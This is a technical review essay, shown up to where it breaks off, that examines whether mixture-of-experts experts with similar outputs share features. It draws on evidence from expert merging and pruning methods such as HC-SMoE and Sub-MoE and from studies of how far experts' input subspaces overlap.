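# Do mixture-of-experts experts with similar outputs capture related features?

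## How a mixture-of-experts layer works and what the assumption says

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. This gives the model a very large capacity with modest computation per word. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call the design the dominant choice for scaling up language models. Its drawback is that every expert has to be kept in memory, including those not used for a particular word, so engineers look for experts that they can combine or remove.

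One popular way to find near-duplicate experts is to feed the same text to every expert and see which ones give similar outputs. This method assumes that two experts with similar outputs hold the same knowledge. The assumption also matters outside compression, because if it is right, what researchers learn about how one expert works internally should largely apply to the experts with similar outputs. A measurement that takes little compute would then save them a lot of work.

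### One token's path through a layer

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and the model predicts the next token from the vector after the last layer.

A layer adds to each token's representation twice, first through an attention step that brings in information from other tokens, and then through a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. An ordinary "dense" model has one feed-forward network per layer and uses all of it for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has N feed-forward networks per layer, called experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, N is 128, and each token goes through 8 experts in each layer. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) lists the model at 48 layers and 30.5 billion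 parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for any one token. The model therefore has 6,144 experts in total, and each token uses 384 of them.

The router decides which ones. It is usually a single matrix W_r with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the token's vector x gives one score per expert, s = W_r x, and the k experts with the highest scores form the chosen set T. The router's scores also determine how much each chosen expert counts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B a softmax function turns the chosen experts' scores into gate values, positive weights that add up to one:

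gᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), with j running over T

Two chosen experts with scores of 2 and 1 would have gate values of about 0.73 and 0.27. An expert outside T has a gate value of zero, so the model does not run it.

Models differ in how they choose and weight experts. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) takes the softmax over all the experts rather than only the chosen ones, so the chosen experts' gate values add up to less than one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the exponential with another function, and in its first several layers a fixed hash function of the token's ID number picks the experts, with no learned choice. Developers also commonly add a training penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly, because otherwise models tend to rely too heavily on a few experts and leave the rest undertrained (Lasy et al., 2026). A token may therefore be sent to a particular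 expert partly to balance the load.

Each chosen expert now does its own computation on x. The typical form is

h = Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), and then fᵢ(x) = W_down h

Two matrices each turn x into a list of intermediate numbers. The Swish function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each number in the first list scales the matching number in the second. W_down then maps the result h back to the size of the running state. The "gate" in W_gate is part of the expert and is unrelated to the router's gate values. The vector fᵢ(x) is the expert output. Researchers who compare experts by their outputs normally use this vector, before the gate value scales it.

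The layer's output is the weighted sum

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x)

and the model adds y to the running state. Later layers receive only the total, with no record of which expert contributed what. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router.

The number of experts varies widely between models. The table's figures for four models come from *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026). The figures for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b come from *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, and those for Kimi K3, a very large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, come from its model card.

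| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 28 | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 896 | 16 | 2 |

### What an expert reads and what it writes

The entries of h are the expert's neurons. Each neuron has one column of W_down to itself, so, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, put it, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the running state. An expert's output is a sum of such pieces:

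fᵢ(x) = Σⱼ hⱼ(x) wⱼ

Here hⱼ(x) is how strongly neuron j fires on this token, and wⱼ is its column of W_down. The formula separates what the expert reads, which is whatever in x makes its neurons fire, from what it writes, which is the set of directions wⱼ along which it changes the running state.

Even a single neuron can respond to seemingly unrelated prompts but have the same effect on the output. Part 1 of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (2026), by the same researchers, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a dense model, that fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

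### Features and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, such as being inside a formula written in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the further an activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

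A space of d dimensions can have only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the idea that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. As a result, features with overlapping directions interfere with each other when they occur together. For several years, superposition was also the leading explanation for why so many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

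That explanation is now in dispute. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that in the vision model where researchers first studied such neurons, the mixtures came from problems in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts something like superposition in the running state but doubts it in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would produce too much noise. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide some direct evidence from a mixture-of-experts model. They found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single role or one role that far outweighs the others. If most neurons are like this, researchers can compare two experts neuron by neuron without first having to separate the features.

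The best-known tool for untangling them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a longer vector z whose entries are nearly all zero, and then rebuilds x from z. Lasy and colleagues use this version:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, and training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Researchers then look at the text on which a given entry is active and try to say what feature it stands for. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model this way in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The entries are best treated as candidate features, because training rewards a good reconstruction from few entries and doesn't check whether the original network uses those directions. Sparse autoencoders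 may not be needed, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that plain neurons are as sparse a set of features as those sparse autoencoders produce.

A linear probe works in the opposite direction, from a known concept to the activations. The researcher labels tokens as having the concept or not, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of activations. Herbst and colleagues limited each probe to k neurons. If a probe does well with k = 1, one neuron is more or less dedicated to that concept. Across 12 models and 58 concepts, they found that this happens more often in experts than in dense networks of comparable active size. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the expert uses it.

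### Why engineers group experts

Experts hold almost all of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31.7 billion parameters, of which 29.8 billion are in the experts. Each token uses about 1.8 billion of the expert parameters, but the other 28 billion still take up memory.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Diversifying the Expert Knowledge for Task-Agnostic Pruning in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that Mixtral-8x7B needs about 88 gigabytes of memory. Newer models are far larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up roughly 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Kimi (2026) recommends running it on 64 or more accelerator chips.

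Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which dropping two of Mixtral's eight experts at random in every layer saved 21 gigabytes but lowered performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 7%. Researchers therefore want a measurement that identifies which experts the model can do without.

### From similar outputs to related features

Zhang and colleagues state the reasoning behind the usual measurement. They observe that many experts respond similarly to the same input, and they take this to indicate that these experts "likely encode similar knowledge". This reasoning contains two inferences, and each needs its own support.

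One inference is from similar outputs to similar functions. An engineer passes a calibration set, a sample of text, through two experts, gets a high similarity score, and concludes that the experts compute nearly the same function. The conclusion is that fᵢ(x) ≈ fⱼ(x) on the tokens the model will process in use, as well as on those in the sample. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) rely on this inference in *Retraining-Free Merging of Sparse MoE via Hierarchical Clustering* when they cite evidence that output similarity "correlates with functional equivalence".

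How safe the step is depends on the sample and the score. Chen and colleagues represent each expert by its average output over the calibration set, then cluster the experts. This average can hide differences between experts. Suppose one expert writes a vector v on prose and −v on code, while another does the reverse. On a sample with equal amounts of prose and code, both average to zero, even though their outputs are opposite on every token. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) acknowledges that the mean output misses this kind of variation and adds a measure of the outputs' spread, but it still infers redundancy from outputs.

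The other inference is that two experts that compute nearly the same function rely on related features to do it. This does not necessarily follow, because an expert's output is a sum, and different terms can add up to the same total. In an upcycled model, all the experts start as copies of one dense network, so their outputs and their internals may both be similar because of that shared origin. This makes it easy to mistake one similarity for evidence of the other.

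Merging replaces several experts with one. It assumes only that experts that score as similar compute similar functions. *MergeMoE* (2025) treats merging as the optimisation problem of finding merged experts that keep the layer's output close to the original. The problem doesn't involve features, so a merge succeeds if the merged expert gives the right outputs, whatever went on inside the experts it replaced.

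Interpretability research needs both steps. Herbst and colleagues describe experts with tasks as narrow as closing brackets in LaTeX. A researcher who labels one expert this way, then applies the same label to another because its outputs look similar, is claiming that the two experts capture related features. Good compression results support that claim only indirectly.

How strong a claim it is depends on what "related" means. There are at least four readings:

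- Same topic. Both experts work on, say, medical text. This is the weakest reading, and two experts could satisfy it while doing quite different things with the text.
- Same triggers. The same features in the input make both experts respond strongly.
- Same written directions. Both experts change the running state along the same directions, whatever set them off.
- Same internal neurons. Each important neuron in one expert has a counterpart in the other that reads and writes the same things. This is the strongest reading, and it implies the two before it.

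*Beyond Routing* (2026) examined small vision models and found experts that responded most strongly to different images, even though the pattern of distances between images was very similar from one expert to the next. Some popular similarity scores compare these patterns, so they would rate those experts as very similar.

*Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026) tested, in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, whether experts that tend to fire together also have similar weights. The correlation was weak for W_gate, between 0.08 and 0.21, and practically zero for W_up and W_down. We can therefore infer little about what two experts output from the fact that they are active on the same tokens. But the near-zero correlations may be misleading, because shuffling an expert's neurons leaves its function unchanged, so a comparison of raw weights can miss a match if the neurons aren't aligned first.

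Some evidence also points towards the strong reading. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) mapped how similar the experts' outputs were, averaged over a long text, and found that these maps resembled maps of the similarity between the experts' neurons. In those models, at least, experts with similar outputs seem to have similar neurons to some degree.

Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from this kind of evidence. Zhang and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, take similar outputs as a sign that experts share knowledge, and therefore that the model can do without some of them. Tian and colleagues hold that experts overlap heavily but still do different useful work, so geometric similarity alone cannot establish redundancy. Lasy and colleagues hold that each expert handles a collection of largely unrelated fine-grained features, so two experts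 could be similar in one function and differ in all the others.

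## The case that similar outputs reveal shared knowledge

The main evidence that experts with similar outputs share knowledge comes from engineers who grouped experts by their outputs, merged each group into one expert, and found that the smaller model still worked. They reason that if one expert can replace several, the originals must have held much the same knowledge. But a model may still work after losing some experts, whichever ones they are, so the argument is strongest where grouping by outputs works better than grouping by something else.

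### Comparing experts on the same text

Two given experts seldom process the same token in normal use, so Zhang and colleagues switched off the router and ran every expert in a layer on the same batch of text. For Mixtral-8x7B, the batch was 32 random samples from C4, a large public collection of web text.

They scored each pair of experts with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The calculation starts with a table K for each expert, with one row and one column per input. The entry in row m and column n measures how similar the expert's output on input m is to its output on input n, for example by taking their dot product. CKA then compares the two experts' tables. In its standard form,

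CKA(Kⁱ, Kʲ) = HSIC(Kⁱ, Kʲ) / √[HSIC(Kⁱ, Kⁱ) × HSIC(Kʲ, Kʲ)]

where HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (s − 1)². Here s is the number of inputs, tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries, and the matrix H subtracts averages. A score of 1 means that both experts arrange the inputs in the same pattern, though they may still write in different directions, because rotating all of an expert's outputs leaves its table unchanged.

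In Mixtral's first layer, experts 2 to 5 had pairwise similarity scores above 0.7. Zhang and colleagues concluded that removing one of them would probably do little harm. In both Mixtral models, they found that experts were most similar in the first and last few layers and more varied in between.

The grouping method treats the experts as points in a network, with each link weighted by the similarity of the two experts it joins. It then seeks the division into r groups that maximizes the total similarity within groups minus the total between groups. An exact solution would take too long, so a greedy procedure repeatedly joins the most similar pair. The paper also reports that cosine similarity, which takes less computation, worked about as well as CKA in practice.

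Each group then becomes one expert whose weights are an average of the members' weights:

θ̂ = Σᵢ αᵢ θᵢ, with Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

They average the members' rows in the router in the same way, which tends to send the new expert more tokens.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also grouped experts by their weights, without running any text through the model. One version lists all of an expert's weights and compares the lists entry by entry. The other first combines the expert's three matrices into one, as if the expert were a linear function. The table gives average scores over seven results, four of them from parts of MMLU. The full models score 66.0 and 70.4.

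| Method | Mixtral-8x7B, 6 experts left | Mixtral-8x7B, 4 left | Mixtral-8x22B, 6 left | Mixtral-8x22B, 4 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group by outputs, average equally | 62.3 | 54.3 | 67.0 | 61.1 |
| Group by listed weights | 61.3 | 54.2 | 35.3 | 29.9 |
| Group by combined weights | 61.6 | 53.7 | 67.6 | 62.6 |
| Search for the best experts to remove | 59.9 | 50.8 | 66.2 | 59.6 |
| Remove the least-used experts | 54.1 | 45.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 |

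Grouping experts by their outputs scores slightly better on the smaller model, while grouping them by combined weights scores better on the larger one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to overfitting, saying that a small text sample may not represent what so many parameters do. They cite a sharp drop in scores on Mixtral-8x22B when they kept only the most-used expert from each group. But the scores printed for that test are identical to the combined-weights scores for Mixtral-8x7B. This looks like a copying error, which leaves little evidence for the overfitting explanation.

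The good results from comparing experts' weights could still support the assumption that similar outputs reveal shared knowledge. Zhang and colleagues expect experts that receive similar tokens to develop similar weights. If comparing weights and comparing outputs produce the same groups, then experts with similar outputs also have similar weights. Similar benchmark scores don't show that the groups are the same, however, because two different groupings could preserve performance equally well.

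A better argument comes from the same test on Mixtral-8x7B, where the numbers appear sound. With six experts left, keeping only the most-used expert in each group scored 62.6, slightly above the 62.3 for averaging. If the discarded experts had held much knowledge of their own, averaging should have saved some of it. Grouping by similarity also matters, because removing the least-used experts regardless of similarity scored only 54.1. These results are close to what we would expect if the experts in a group can replace each other.

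Two further checks support this conclusion. When Zhang and colleagues looked for similar experts using random inputs instead of text, the pruned model's performance collapsed, so the useful similarity lies in how experts respond to real language. They also ran a search that used MMLU to pick the best two experts to remove from each layer. The resulting model scored 62.2 on MMLU, while grouping experts by outputs scored 61.2 without using the test.

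The search also found that removing almost any two experts from a single layer did little harm, whether or not they were similar. The exception was one expert near the start of the model, whose removal could make the whole model fail. Most removals therefore give weak evidence about the particular experts removed, at least until the removals add up across many layers.

Training history also matters. Zhang and colleagues cut DeepSeek-MoE-16B and Qwen2-57B-14A from 64 experts per layer to 48, and found the DeepSeek model harder to shrink. DeepSeek's experts started from random weights, while Qwen's were upcycled from a dense model and may owe some of their similarity to that common origin. DeepSeek-MoE also has shared experts that learn general knowledge, which may push the other experts to differ.

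### From router scores to outputs

An earlier method, M-SMoE, compares experts by the scores the router gives them. In *Merge, Then Compress*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) record these scores for every token in a batch and take the cosine between two experts' lists of scores. They reason that if two experts' rows in the router's weight matrix are alike, the router sends them similar tokens, so training pushes them in similar directions. They also think it intuitive that similar experts will get similar scores on most tokens.

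M-SMoE first reorders each expert's neurons to match those of a reference expert, so that averaging combines corresponding neurons. It keeps the most-used experts as "dominant" and groups every other expert with the dominant expert that has the most similar scores. It then averages each group, giving more weight to experts that process more tokens. On models fine-tuned for a particular task, which it was designed for, M-SMoE cut memory by up to 60% with no loss of performance.

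Chen and colleagues wanted a compression method that works without retraining or knowledge of the task. They object that router scores describe which tokens an expert should receive, and that these preferences vary with the data. They compare experts by their outputs because a compressed layer should reproduce the original layer's outputs. They cite work on whether separately trained networks learn the same features, and ZipIt, a technique for merging whole models, to support the link between similar outputs and equivalent functions.

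The HC-SMoE method runs every expert on 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens from C4, or 65,536 tokens in total, and averages each expert's outputs into a single vector oᵢ. As described earlier, this averaging can miss opposing outputs. The distance between two experts is the straight-line distance between their vectors, ‖oᵢ − oⱼ‖.

Grouping proceeds from the bottom up. Each expert starts as its own group, and at every step the two closest groups join. The distance between groups A and B is the average over all pairs with one expert in each:

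d(A, B) = (1 / |A||B|) Σ ‖oₐ − o_b‖, over all a in A and b in B

This rule is called average linkage. Single linkage uses only the closest pair, and complete linkage uses only the most distant pair. If three experts were on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3, the experts at 0 and 1 would be grouped first. Their group would then be 2 away from the third expert under single linkage, 2.5 under average linkage and 3 under complete linkage.

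Once the target number of groups remains, HC-SMoE merges the experts in each group by averaging their weights in proportion to how many tokens each expert receives. It does not change the router. Tokens routed to any member of a group go to the merged expert, and if the router picks two members, the merged expert's output is weighted by the sum of their gate values.

Chen and colleagues back this up with an error bound. Write f̄ᵢ(x) for the average output of the group that contains expert i. If each expert's output gives way to its group's average, the squared change in the layer's output is at most

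Σᵢ gᵢ(x) ‖fᵢ(x) − f̄ᵢ(x)‖²

If the experts in a group give nearly the same output on a token, merging them hardly changes the layer's output on that token. This is a sound reason to infer that experts with similar outputs can be merged safely.

But HC-SMoE averages weights, while the bound concerns an average of outputs. Take two experts with one neuron each, both computing w × max(0, ux) for an input x. One has u = 2 and w = 1, and the other has u = 1 and w = 2. For an input of 1, both output 2, but an expert with their averaged weights, u = w = 1.5, outputs 2.25. Since experts with identical outputs can still merge badly, a successful merge is some evidence that the experts were also alike internally, provided that the merge changed something that matters.

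### How much the merged models kept

Chen and colleagues tested HC-SMoE mainly on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, which has 60 routed experts per layer. They used eight standard multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, on which the full model averages 60.1%.

| Method | 45 experts left | 30 experts left |
|---|---|---|
| HC-SMoE | 57.2% | 52.2% |
| Removing the least-used experts | 55.0% | 45.3% |
| M-SMoE | 53.5% | 32.2% |

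Five of the tests have four answer choices and three have two, so guessing would average about 34.4%. M-SMoE with 30 experts has therefore lost all the ability the tests measure. HC-SMoE with 30 experts keeps about 70% of the full model's margin over guessing, and the best pruning method keeps about 42%.

The comparison with M-SMoE is less informative than the 20-point gap suggests. M-SMoE also groups experts in a single pass, protects the most-used ones, and lets the number of experts differ between layers. Here it runs without the fine-tuning its developers intended. Any of these could have hurt its performance.

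Comparing the final layer's outputs before and after compression gives more direct support. Chen and colleagues used the same clustering procedure with three different similarity scores. With 45 experts left, the error was 3,807 when they grouped experts by outputs, 7,572 by router scores and 9,308 by weights. With 30 left, the order was the same but the gaps were proportionally smaller, with errors of 8,143, 10,022 and 11,400. Output similarity was the best of the three guides for preserving what the model computes.

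The groupings also held up fairly well when the text changed. Replacing C4 with mathematics problems or questions about Python code shifted the average score by less than a point when 45 experts were left. With 30 left, it lowered the average by two to two and a half points, while on Mixtral with four experts left, it raised the score by one to two points. If the similarities were accidents of one sample, the results should have varied more.

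On Mixtral, the advantage over pruning is small. The full model averages 67.5%. With six experts per layer, HC-SMoE scores 64.3%, and pruning by searching every combination of experts to remove scores 63.6%. With four, the two methods tie at 57.3%. HC-SMoE takes 112 seconds, while the search takes about an hour and would be infeasible on Qwen. Still, if merging preserves knowledge that pruning discards, HC-SMoE should have beaten a good pruning method with four experts. It does so when average linkage is replaced with single linkage, which raises its score to 58.8%, but single linkage is not the default.

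Chen and colleagues state the assumption most plainly when discussing more extreme compression: "experts with similar outputs are likely to capture related features or patterns". They offer this to explain why HC-SMoE still scores 44.9% on Qwen with only 15 of the 60 experts left, when the pruning methods have fallen to about the level of guessing. The explanation fits the result, but they measured test scores and did not examine features, so the experiment can't distinguish shared features from outputs that happen to agree.

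### The choice of grouping rule

If output similarity identifies experts that can replace each other, it should do so under any reasonable grouping rule. Chen and colleagues tried three linkage rules with three similarity scores on Qwen, reduced to 45 experts. They report results for four of the eight tests, on which the full model averages 56.3% and guessing would average 37.5%.

| Linkage rule | Outputs | Weights | Router scores |
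|---|---|---|---|
| Single (closest pair) | 53.8% | 52.3% | 32.6% |
| Average | 54.6% | 52.3% | 31.5% |
| Complete (most distant pair) | 39.1% | 36.8% | 53.0% |

Under complete linkage, grouping experts by outputs nearly destroys the model, while grouping them by router scores works well. When each measure is used with its best linkage rule, outputs lead router scores by only 1.6 points. Much of the apparent weakness of router scores therefore came from using them with an unsuitable rule.

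To explain the reversal, Chen and colleagues suggest that router scores mark sharp boundaries between experts with different activation patterns, which suits complete linkage. In their account, outputs and weights have subtler similarities that the most distant pair can hide, so clustering by them requires a rule based on average or closest distances.

This describes the pattern more than it explains it. Complete linkage is by far the worst rule for grouping experts by their outputs, even though it sounds like the safest way to find interchangeable ones. It joins two groups only if even their least similar members are fairly close.

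Group size may be part of the answer. A method can reduce 60 experts to 45 by merging 16 into one, which leaves 44 untouched, or by merging 15 pairs, which leaves 30 untouched. Complete linkage tends to produce compact groups of similar size, so it may alter many more experts than the other rules.

In *SLEM*, Kim, Soro and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of group size directly by rerunning several merging methods on newer models with each group limited to two experts. On ERNIE-4.5, a model with 21 billion parameters, the limit lowered HC-SMoE's scores with a quarter of the experts removed from 65.3% to 55.5% on knowledge tests and from 45.6% to 19.7% on mathematics and coding. On LFM2, a smaller model, HC-SMoE's knowledge score rose slightly, but its mathematics and coding score fell from 43.6% to 2.5%. Kim and colleagues suspect that the limit hurts because it leaves fewer of the original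 experts unmerged. They cite a finding from the paper on REAP, a competing pruning method, that many of HC-SMoE's groups contain only one expert.

A limit of two forces merges between less similar experts, so the drop doesn't show that the similarity score is wrong. But the drop does suggest that these models contain few pairs of experts that can replace each other, and that part of HC-SMoE's success comes from the experts it leaves unmerged.

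Chen and colleagues also merged the same groups in three ways: a plain average, an average weighted by use, and a method that first matches each neuron to its most similar counterpart in one reference expert. On Qwen with 45 experts left, all three scored between 57.1% and 57.2%. They think the method hardly matters because the experts in a group already work alike. If so, the result is quite strong evidence that those experts are similar internally, since plain averaging should fail when corresponding neurons are in different positions. But the three methods would also score about the same if most groups held a single expert and the few large groups held experts that the model scarcely needs.

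Other grouping procedures show the same sensitivity. K-means clustering repeatedly assigns each expert to the nearest of several centres and moves the centres until the groups settle. With the same output vectors and 30 experts left, Qwen scored 45.2% on the four tests when K-means started from randomly chosen experts, 32.0% when it started from the first 30, and 49.9% with HC-SMoE.

Chen and colleagues also compared the similarity scores on Mixtral using M-SMoE's single-pass grouping. Output similarity beat weight similarity by 0.3 points with six experts left and by 1.1 points with four, and router scores did far worse than either. Outputs did best in most of these tests, but usually by only a small margin over weights.

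HC-SMoE did better in Kim and colleagues' main results, which didn't limit group size. On ERNIE-4.5 and OLMoE, it kept more knowledge than any other method, including SLEM, which groups experts by a compressed version of their weights and needs no sample text. With the number of experts in ERNIE reduced by a quarter, HC-SMoE scored 65.3% on knowledge, against 58.7% for SLEM and about 50% for M-SMoE. These results are stronger evidence for HC-SMoE because they come from a competing team rather than its own developers.

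Tests that require a model to write out an answer showed larger losses. When HC-SMoE cut the number of experts in OLMoE by a quarter, the model's knowledge score fell from 59.0% to 51.5%, but its average on mathematics and coding fell from 39.2% to 3.3%. Chen and colleagues' eight tests all involve choosing among given answers. An expert that seems redundant on such tests may be essential for working through a problem, where one error can make the later steps wrong.

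### Methods that still rely on the premise

Sub-MoE compares outputs token by token. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-MoE*, define the similarity of two experts over m tokens as

Sim(i, j) = (1/m) Σₗ cos(fᵢ(xₗ), fⱼ(xₗ))

Two experts that output opposite vectors on every token score −1 on this measure, even if their average outputs are the same. Sub-MoE groups the experts with K-means, and it can cluster two neighbouring layers together so that the more redundant layer loses more experts.

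Li, Zhu and colleagues don't expect experts with similar outputs to have similar weights. They cite a measured similarity of only 0.1 to 0.3 between Mixtral's experts, and argue that experts with similar functions often have different internal representations, so averaging them directly causes conflicts. Zhang and colleagues share their premise about outputs but expected similar experts to have similar weights.

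To reduce the conflicts, Sub-MoE places the weight matrices of a group of experts side by side and factorises them together. Each expert's matrix then has the form Wᵢ = UΣVᵢᵀ, where the group shares U and Σ but each expert has its own Vᵢ. The method averages the Vᵢ and rebuilds one matrix. Because U and Σ are shared, this gives exactly the same result as averaging the Wᵢ, so any benefit must come from the other steps, such as setting some entries of the Vᵢ to zero before averaging.

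Sub-MoE's results are still good. The full Mixtral model averages 67% on the eight tests that Chen and colleagues used. Sub-MoE scores 64% with six experts left and 58% with four, while the Sub-MoE paper reports 61% and 51% for HC-SMoE. Chen and colleagues reported 57.3% for HC-SMoE with four experts, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on which HC-SMoE run is used. The gap is widest on Qwen3-30B-A3B. With half of its 128 experts left, Sub-MoE scores 57% and HC-SMoE scores 38%, which is only a little above guessing.

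Li, Zhu and colleagues also tested the premise by varying how they grouped experts while merging them the same way. With six Mixtral experts left, accuracy was 64% when they grouped experts by outputs, 61% by router scores, 59% by weights, and 61% at random. Grouping by outputs was therefore about three points more accurate than random grouping, while grouping by weights was slightly less accurate. They kept most of the accuracy whichever experts they merged.

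Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, supports the premise more strongly. The full model's perplexity on C4 is 7.33. Grouping experts at random raised it to 9.63, while grouping them by output raised it to 8.54, so choosing experts with similar outputs avoided almost half of the increase. Using 32 text samples instead of 128 raised perplexity from 8.54 to 23.89, so Sub-MoE needs a fair amount of text to estimate the similarities and usage counts it relies on.

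There is also a mathematical result in favour of clustering by outputs. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) measures the similarity of two experts as

ρᵢⱼ = E[fᵢ · fⱼ] / √(E[‖fᵢ‖²] E[‖fⱼ‖²])

where E is the average over tokens. It proves that if the experts fall into groups that are far enough apart in their outputs, average-linkage clustering recovers exactly those groups. This justifies the clustering step when such groups exist. Whether a real model has them is a separate matter, and since the theorem defines the groups by outputs alone, it has no bearing on features.

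Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same premise in *ITC-MoE*, which compresses diffusion language models without merging experts. These models fill in many masked tokens at once over several rounds. The researchers computed CKA between the outputs of experts in SDAR-30B-A3B-Chat, which has 128 experts per layer, and interpreted the repeated patterns as a sign of redundancy across experts.

ITC-MoE instead rebuilds every expert's weights from a smaller set of shared matrices, mixed in different proportions for each expert. Experts can then have much in common and still differ, so this method requires less similarity between them than merging does. With 30% of the parameters in the expert layers removed, the model scored 96.3% on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, down from 98.7%. Its score fell from 90.6% to 63.5% on GSM8K, which has harder word problems, and from 65.8% to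 47.5% on the programming test MBPP.

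## The case that overlapping experts still compute different things

Two experts can receive nearly the same inputs and do different things with them. Given tokens from inside a LaTeX formula, one expert might push the model towards a closing bracket while another pushes it towards a variable name. Tian and colleagues argue that experts in real models often overlap in this way, so overlap alone doesn't make an expert redundant. Liu (2026), in *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization*, reaches a similar view with different measurements.

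### How far the experts' inputs overlap

Tian and colleagues studied three layers in each of six open models: OLMoE, Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They recorded the vectors entering each layer and grouped them by the experts the router chose. For each expert, they used principal component analysis to find the 128 directions in which its inputs varied most. These directions span a subspace, a flat slice through the full space.

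They measured the distance between two experts' subspaces U and V from the 128 angles θ between matching directions:

d(U, V) = √[(1/128) Σ sin² θᵢ]

On a scale where identical subspaces are 0 apart and perpendicular ones are 1 apart, the subspaces of two experts in OLMoE's fourth layer were 0.84 apart on average. Tian and colleagues also measured how much the inputs of a single expert vary. They picked sample points among an expert's inputs, took the 256 inputs nearest to each point, and found the 128 main directions of each neighbourhood. These local subspaces were on average 0.88 away from the expert's overall subspace, slightly farther than two experts were from each other.

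The Expert Subspace Separation Index divides the distance between experts by this local distance. It is 0.96 for the OLMoE layer, which means that two experts' inputs differ in direction about as much as one expert's inputs differ between neighbourhoods. The index would be well above one if each expert handled a separate region of the input space. Across the 18 layers, it ranged from 0.776 to 1.060, with a median of 0.969. Mixtral had the lowest values, but its average expert receives a quarter of all tokens, so some overlap is hard to avoid.

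The index probably understates the separation. Estimating 128 directions from only 256 points introduces errors into the local subspaces, which increase the local distances and lower the index. The raw distances are still evidence of a real overlap. Two random subspaces of this size in OLMoE's 2,048-dimensional space would be about 0.97 apart. Measured by the average of cos² θ, a distance of 0.84 means that two experts share roughly 30% of their subspaces, compared with 6% by chance.

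*SD-MoE* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It compares the strongest directions in different experts' weight matrices. In a DeepSeek model, the top 1% of directions had a similarity of about 0.8 between experts, while the rest had about 0.1. The score uses only the best-matching pair of directions, so 0.8 doesn't mean that all of the top 1% match. In Qwen1.5-MoE, nearly every token activated the strongest directions. Shuffling the words of a text disturbed these directions more than the others, which suggests that they mainly carry syntax.

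Training would naturally produce this pattern. For each token, training changes a weight matrix by an amount proportional to δxᵀ, where x is the input and δ is an error signal, so the weights change along the directions of the inputs. If all inputs have a few strong directions in common, every expert learns to respond to those directions, whichever tokens it receives. Two experts could then respond similarly to general features of language but differently to the more specific features carried by weaker directions.

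### Whether the router picks experts that complement each other

Overlapping experts are not necessarily interchangeable. Tian and colleagues measured how much of each token's vector lay outside the combined subspaces of the experts chosen for it, then repeated the measurement with other experts that handle similar numbers of tokens. In all 18 layers, more of the vector lay outside the other experts' subspaces. The ratio of this portion to the portion outside the chosen experts' subspaces ranged from 1.012 in a Gemma4 layer to 1.901 in a DeepSeek layer, with a median of 1.283.

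Some of that advantage follows from the method. Each expert's subspace comes from tokens that the router sent to it, so other tokens sent to that expert should also fit the subspace. The result is good evidence that the router is consistent, but little evidence of what the experts compute.

Tian and colleagues also tested a common explanation of why models use several experts per token, which is that the first expert covers a token's main directions and the others cover what remains. If this is right, a chosen expert should be especially useful alongside the experts the router chose with it.

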